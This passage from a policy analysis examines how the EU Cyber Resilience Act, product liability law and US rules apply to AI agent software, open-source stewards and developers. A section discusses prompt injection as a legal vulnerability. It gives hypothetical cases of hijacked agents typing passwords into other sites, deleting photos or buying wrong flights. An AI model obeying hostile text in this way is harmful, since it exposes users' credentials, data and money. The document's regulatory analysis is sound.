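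An organisation that only uses an agent may have duties under other laws. The NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and others to manage their cybersecurity risks. Data protection law applies to anyone whose agent reads customers' messages. A user who substantially modifies the software and supplies the result to others commercially becomes a manufacturer.

### Reporting attacks since September 2026

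Manufacturers must now report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe security incidents, such as an intruder using the release system to publish malware. Reports go through one platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A company that learns attackers are using a flaw in its browser tool must send an early warning within 24 hours. Within 72 hours of the discovery, it must describe the general nature of the flaw and what users can do about it. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

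The company must also tell affected users, and the national team can warn them if the company is too slow. None of these deadlines requires the company to finish the repair by a particular day.

It isn't always clear when the reporting period begins. The scan that found PraisonAI's missing login without starting an agent would probably not count as exploitation. The attacks on Sysdig's Langflow decoys are harder to classify, because the act refers to exploitation without the system owner's permission, and the owner of a decoy puts it online to attract attackers. A manufacturer that learned of such attacks would do better to report them, since the attackers would probably target real users next.

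#### Whether stewards have to report yet

OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives December 2027 as the start of stewards' duties. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers and gives no later date for them. OpenSSF's reading fits the CRA's text better, because Article 24, which extends reporting to stewards, did not take effect early. The only parts that did were Article 14, which is addressed to manufacturers, and a chapter on testing bodies.

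Article 24 also refers to the paragraphs of Article 14 that require a report but not to those that set the deadlines. ENISA applies the same deadlines to both groups, which is probably what lawmakers intended. Since stewards can't be fined, uncertainty about the deadlines matters less for them than it would for a company.

#### The first three months

The reporting platform was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It opened without the function for voluntary reports, so volunteers could not use it to warn the authorities. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published how many reports have arrived or how many concerned open-source components.

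Official evidence may not arrive until September 2028, the deadline for both ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform. The penalties article is not among the parts of the act that took effect early, so on the wording of the act, a manufacturer that ignored the duty this autumn could not yet be fined. A low number of reports in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that few attacks had occurred. ENISA could publish quarterly totals now, with the median time from early warning to fix, without revealing any flaw.

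### The main duties from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers have to assess a product's risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and give it secure default settings. The rule on default settings would count against a gateway that came with an example administrator key, like the ones Wiz found on LiteLLM installations. A browser tool that lets an agent enter passwords on any site by default would also be hard to justify.

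Manufacturers must fix flaws without delay and, where technically feasible, release security updates separately from new features. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Automatic installation would help people like the Flowise users who were slow to update. Manufacturers must also distribute updates securely, which is just as important.

Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, unless people will probably use it for less time. That is a long commitment for companies that rename their products within months. But a manufacturer may limit fixes to its latest version if users can move to it for free and without paying to change their equipment or other software.

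Each product also needs a list of components that covers at least its direct dependencies. A list of only direct dependencies would have missed LiteLLM in many products, because agent tools often install it through another package.

The most useful duty for open-source projects applies when a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component of its commercial product. The manufacturer must report the flaw to the component's maintainer, fix it in its own product and share any fix it has written. For example, a company that sells a service tool built on Starlette could no longer lawfully patch its own copy without sharing the patch.

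#### Prompt injection

The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions in hostile text fits that definition, and no framework can remove it completely. On a strict reading, nobody could lawfully sell a browser agent in the EU, because its maker would know when selling it that it had an exploitable vulnerability.

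That reading is unlikely to prevail. The requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, which leaves room to treat injection as a risk to contain. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the framework stops a manipulated model from doing serious harm, such as typing an airline password into another site. Technical standards could settle the question, but as of mid-September the EU had not published any harmonised standards for the act (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, so until one exists, agent makers have to defend their own judgement.

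### A company that sells a hosted browser tool

Suppose a company in San Francisco with 30 employees and a turnover of €4 million publishes a free browser tool and sells access to a version it hosts. Whether the act applies depends on how the free tool and the paid service are connected.

A company's free tool is probably a commercial product if it serves as a platform for selling the company's hosted service, for example by sending users there when they need more capacity. If the tool works fully without the hosted service and the company earns nothing through it, the company can argue that the tool is unmonetised. That argument would be weak if the company's website presented the tool as the first step towards a subscription.

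A hosted version that customers reach only through a website is generally outside the act. The act does cover remote processing if the manufacturer designed it and a product needs it to perform one of its functions. For example, if customers install the company's software and it sends pages to the company's servers for processing, those servers count as part of the product.

A 30-person company that offered only a website would generally be outside both laws, because NIS2 covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. This would be true even if the company's agents held thousands of customers' passwords. Data protection law would still apply.

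The act lists browsers as "important" products, which may need an outside assessment. A product isn't put in that category just because it includes a browser, so a tool that controls Chromium probably doesn't count as important, though a complete browser with a built-in agent probably does. Manufacturers of open-source products on the list can still assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

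If the company is a manufacturer, it already has to report exploited flaws, including those in versions it released before the act. If it has no office in the EU, it reports in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its main importer or distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where most of its EU users are, which the publisher of a free download may not know. As a small enterprise, it can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but once penalties apply, it can be fined for missing the 72-hour one.

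By December 2027, the company needs a risk assessment, a component list, a disclosure policy and a contact point that isn't only a chatbot. Older versions are exempt unless the company substantially modifies them. An update that gives an agent new powers could easily qualify, so a frequently updated product won't stay exempt for long.

### A foundation behind a free agent

The OpenClaw Foundation fits most of the definition of a steward. It is a legal person, it employs engineers to maintain one project, and it earns nothing from selling the software. Under the act's preamble, regular help from manufacturers that build the software into their own products is a sign that the software is intended for commercial use. OpenClaw has several corporate supporters, and its version 2.0 has features for companies.

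There is some doubt about a foundation's duties because OpenClaw began as a personal assistant. If a foundation's agent were only for private use, the foundation might have no duties. A foundation that sold a hosted version, however, could start to look like a manufacturer. The preamble protects non-profits that spend all their surplus on non-profit aims, but it is less certain how far that protection extends to a foundation with a large paid service.

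As a steward, the foundation would need a documented policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. It would have to show the policy to regulators on request and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. It would also have to report any break-in to the systems it provides for developers and inform users.

OpenClaw already has an incident plan and a security policy, so the extra paperwork should be modest. The act doesn't require a steward to fix a particular flaw or support a version for five years. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw takes on those duties for the whole product. This division is sensible, but it leaves people who download OpenClaw directly without a manufacturer responsible for those duties.

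### A lone developer who accepts donations

An individual who publishes an MCP server can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons. ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a draft guide from an industry working group, says the same but notes that the group was checking this with the Commission. But an individual can be a manufacturer, so the developer's legal duties depend on whether they make money from the server.

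Suppose the developer spends €600 a year on hosting and test accounts and receives €2,400 in donations, €1,800 more than the bills. But the act refers to the costs of "design, development and provision", which should include the developer's work. At €50 an hour, 36 hours of work would account for the difference. The act doesn't set an hourly rate or specify which records to keep.

The developer is probably exempt even without this calculation, because accepting donations with no intention of making a profit is not a commercial activity. Under the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, as summarised by the compliance site Sorena, voluntary donations are unlikely to make a project commercial if people can get the software, source code and updates without donating. A developer who gave security fixes to paying sponsors first would have a much weaker case for exemption and would leave everyone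 else exposed.

A company that builds the server into a product it sells has to check the server and fix its flaws, even if the developer has disappeared. If the developer also runs the server for other people, data protection law may apply to any personal data it handles.

### Paying for harm

The Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators punish a manufacturer, but compensation for victims comes from other laws. The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software even without proof of fault, and a lack of security updates can count as a defect. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

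The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim against the company that sold the agent. If the agent spends €200 on the wrong flight, they will probably have to rely on their bank or on contract law.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that aren't on any checklist. It works badly when victims can't prove what caused their loss, and an agent's owner may find it hard to show whether the cause was a software flaw, a model's mistake or their own settings. Published court decisions would help show whether liability works, as would insurers charging less for agents with safer defaults. A rise in claims alone could mean either that products had become more dangerous or that victims had learned to use the law.

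### The American approach

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. In early 2026 NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents and started an initiative on agent standards, which includes work on open protocols and on how agents prove their identity. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but they could influence companies if buyers put them in contracts or courts treated them as evidence of reasonable care.

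Federal purchasing rules have loosened. From 2022 the White House budget office required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it withdrew the general requirement and let each agency choose its own checks according to risk. The attestation forms gave little proof of what suppliers did, but each agency must now decide what to ask about AI agents. A small supplier may face a different questionnaire from each one.

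In the United States, the firmest legal duty falls on users. When CISA lists a flaw as exploited, civilian federal agencies have to deal with it by a set date. CISA's 2021 directive gave them two weeks by default for recent flaws and allowed shorter deadlines. If no fix exists, an agency may have to remove the product. The rule doesn't require maintainers to write a fix, and it applies only after attacks have begun.

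Besides the planned defence bill amendment on the CVE Program, two bills in Congress would fill some of the gaps. One, which the House passed in March 2025, would require federal contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. The other, the AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

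The American system responds quickly to known attacks on government machines, while the EU's is better designed to prevent flaws in products sold to the public. Neither system gives much direct protection to people who download a free agent at home.

### Who should carry the burden

Companies that sell agents are best placed to bear legal duties. They can raise prices to pay for security staff, they know which customers have their product, and they benefit from code that others maintain for free. A duty to share fixes also reduces free riding, because every competitor has to share them too.

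AI labs should have similar duties when they sell agents, and some duties when they supply models. Under the act, a framework's manufacturer is not responsible for a model that another company designed and runs. A lab that offers a model only as an online service may not count as a manufacturer. Lawmakers could require labs to measure how often hostile text takes control of each new model and to warn framework developers if the rate rises. The labs would object that a published rate soon goes out of date because attackers adapt. But a framework's maintainers are still better off with a rough warning than finding out from an attack.

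Volunteers are a bad target for legal duties. A person with a full-time job can't promise to answer within 24 hours, and the easiest way to avoid a fine is to stop publishing, which would leave users with more abandoned software. Some volunteers maintain code that millions of people depend on, but the companies that profit from that code are better able to pay for repairs.

Even a law that exempts volunteers can create work for them, because manufacturers have to check the components they use and many will send the maintainers questions. If 200 companies each sent a form that took half an hour, one maintainer would spend 100 hours answering them. Maintainers can publish one set of answers and ignore the forms. The act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations, which a company could pay for on a project's behalf. Fermigier found no such scheme in place in September.

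The duties will have worked if, after December 2027, companies send more usable fixes to open-source projects and users of commercial agents get fixes sooner. Researchers should compare commercial agents sold in the EU with similar ones sold only elsewhere, since better AI tools could speed up repairs everywhere. They should also count the projects that close or block European users because of the law.

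### Other tools for regulators

#### Purchasing conditions

Governments can demand more from their suppliers without regulating anyone else. From 11 December 2027, EU countries buying products covered by the act will have to consider the manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities. A ministry buying a browser agent could ask for the dates of the agent's last ten security fixes and evidence that the supplier supports the projects the agent depends on.

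Such conditions work only if suppliers want government customers, and complicated ones favour large firms. Whether suppliers with these contracts fix flaws faster than before, and whether their other customers get the same fixes, is better evidence of success than signed forms.

#### Public funding

Public money can pay for work that a legal duty would require without funding. *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) describes an EU-funded project that offers free tools for identifying components, handling vulnerabilities and preparing compliance documents. These tools could save small agent companies considerable time, but better documentation doesn't fix flaws in software such as Starlette.

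The act's preamble asks EU countries to consider spending the revenue from fines on cybersecurity. Paying maintainers of shared components would be a good use of it, though fines are too irregular to cover salaries. Funding works if the funded projects fix confirmed flaws faster than similar unfunded projects.

#### A safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour protects researchers from legal action if they look for flaws in good faith. It matters most for hosted agents and remote MCP servers, because testing them requires contacting someone else's machine. Padilla's study of MCP servers included demonstrations on live servers, which could bring legal trouble in some countries even though the purpose was to get the flaws fixed.

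The Cyber Resilience Act protects people who report a flaw from extra liability for reporting it, but it doesn't clearly protect the testing they did to find it. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

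A statutory safe harbour should require researchers to take no more data than they need, avoid disrupting the service and report promptly. Companies fear that criminals would claim its protection after being caught, so the conditions should depend on what a person did, not on their job title. If it works, valid reports about hosted agents should rise and legal threats against researchers should fall, without more outages or data leaks from testing.

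#### Support for the CVE system

Manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaws they fix, so the act will probably increase the number of vulnerability records, but it doesn't fund the people who assign and check CVE IDs. ENISA will add reported flaws to a European database once a fix exists and the manufacturer agrees. The database could give users a second source if American funding fails, but it could also create another set of conflicting severity scores.

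The EU and the United States could share the cost of the CVE Program and publish how well it performs. For agent software, the most useful measure would be the share of serious flaws that have a CVE ID and an accurate list of affected versions within a week of the project's advisory. If maintainers still wait three or four weeks for an ID, as rclone's did, the extra money isn't reaching the part of the process that causes the delay.
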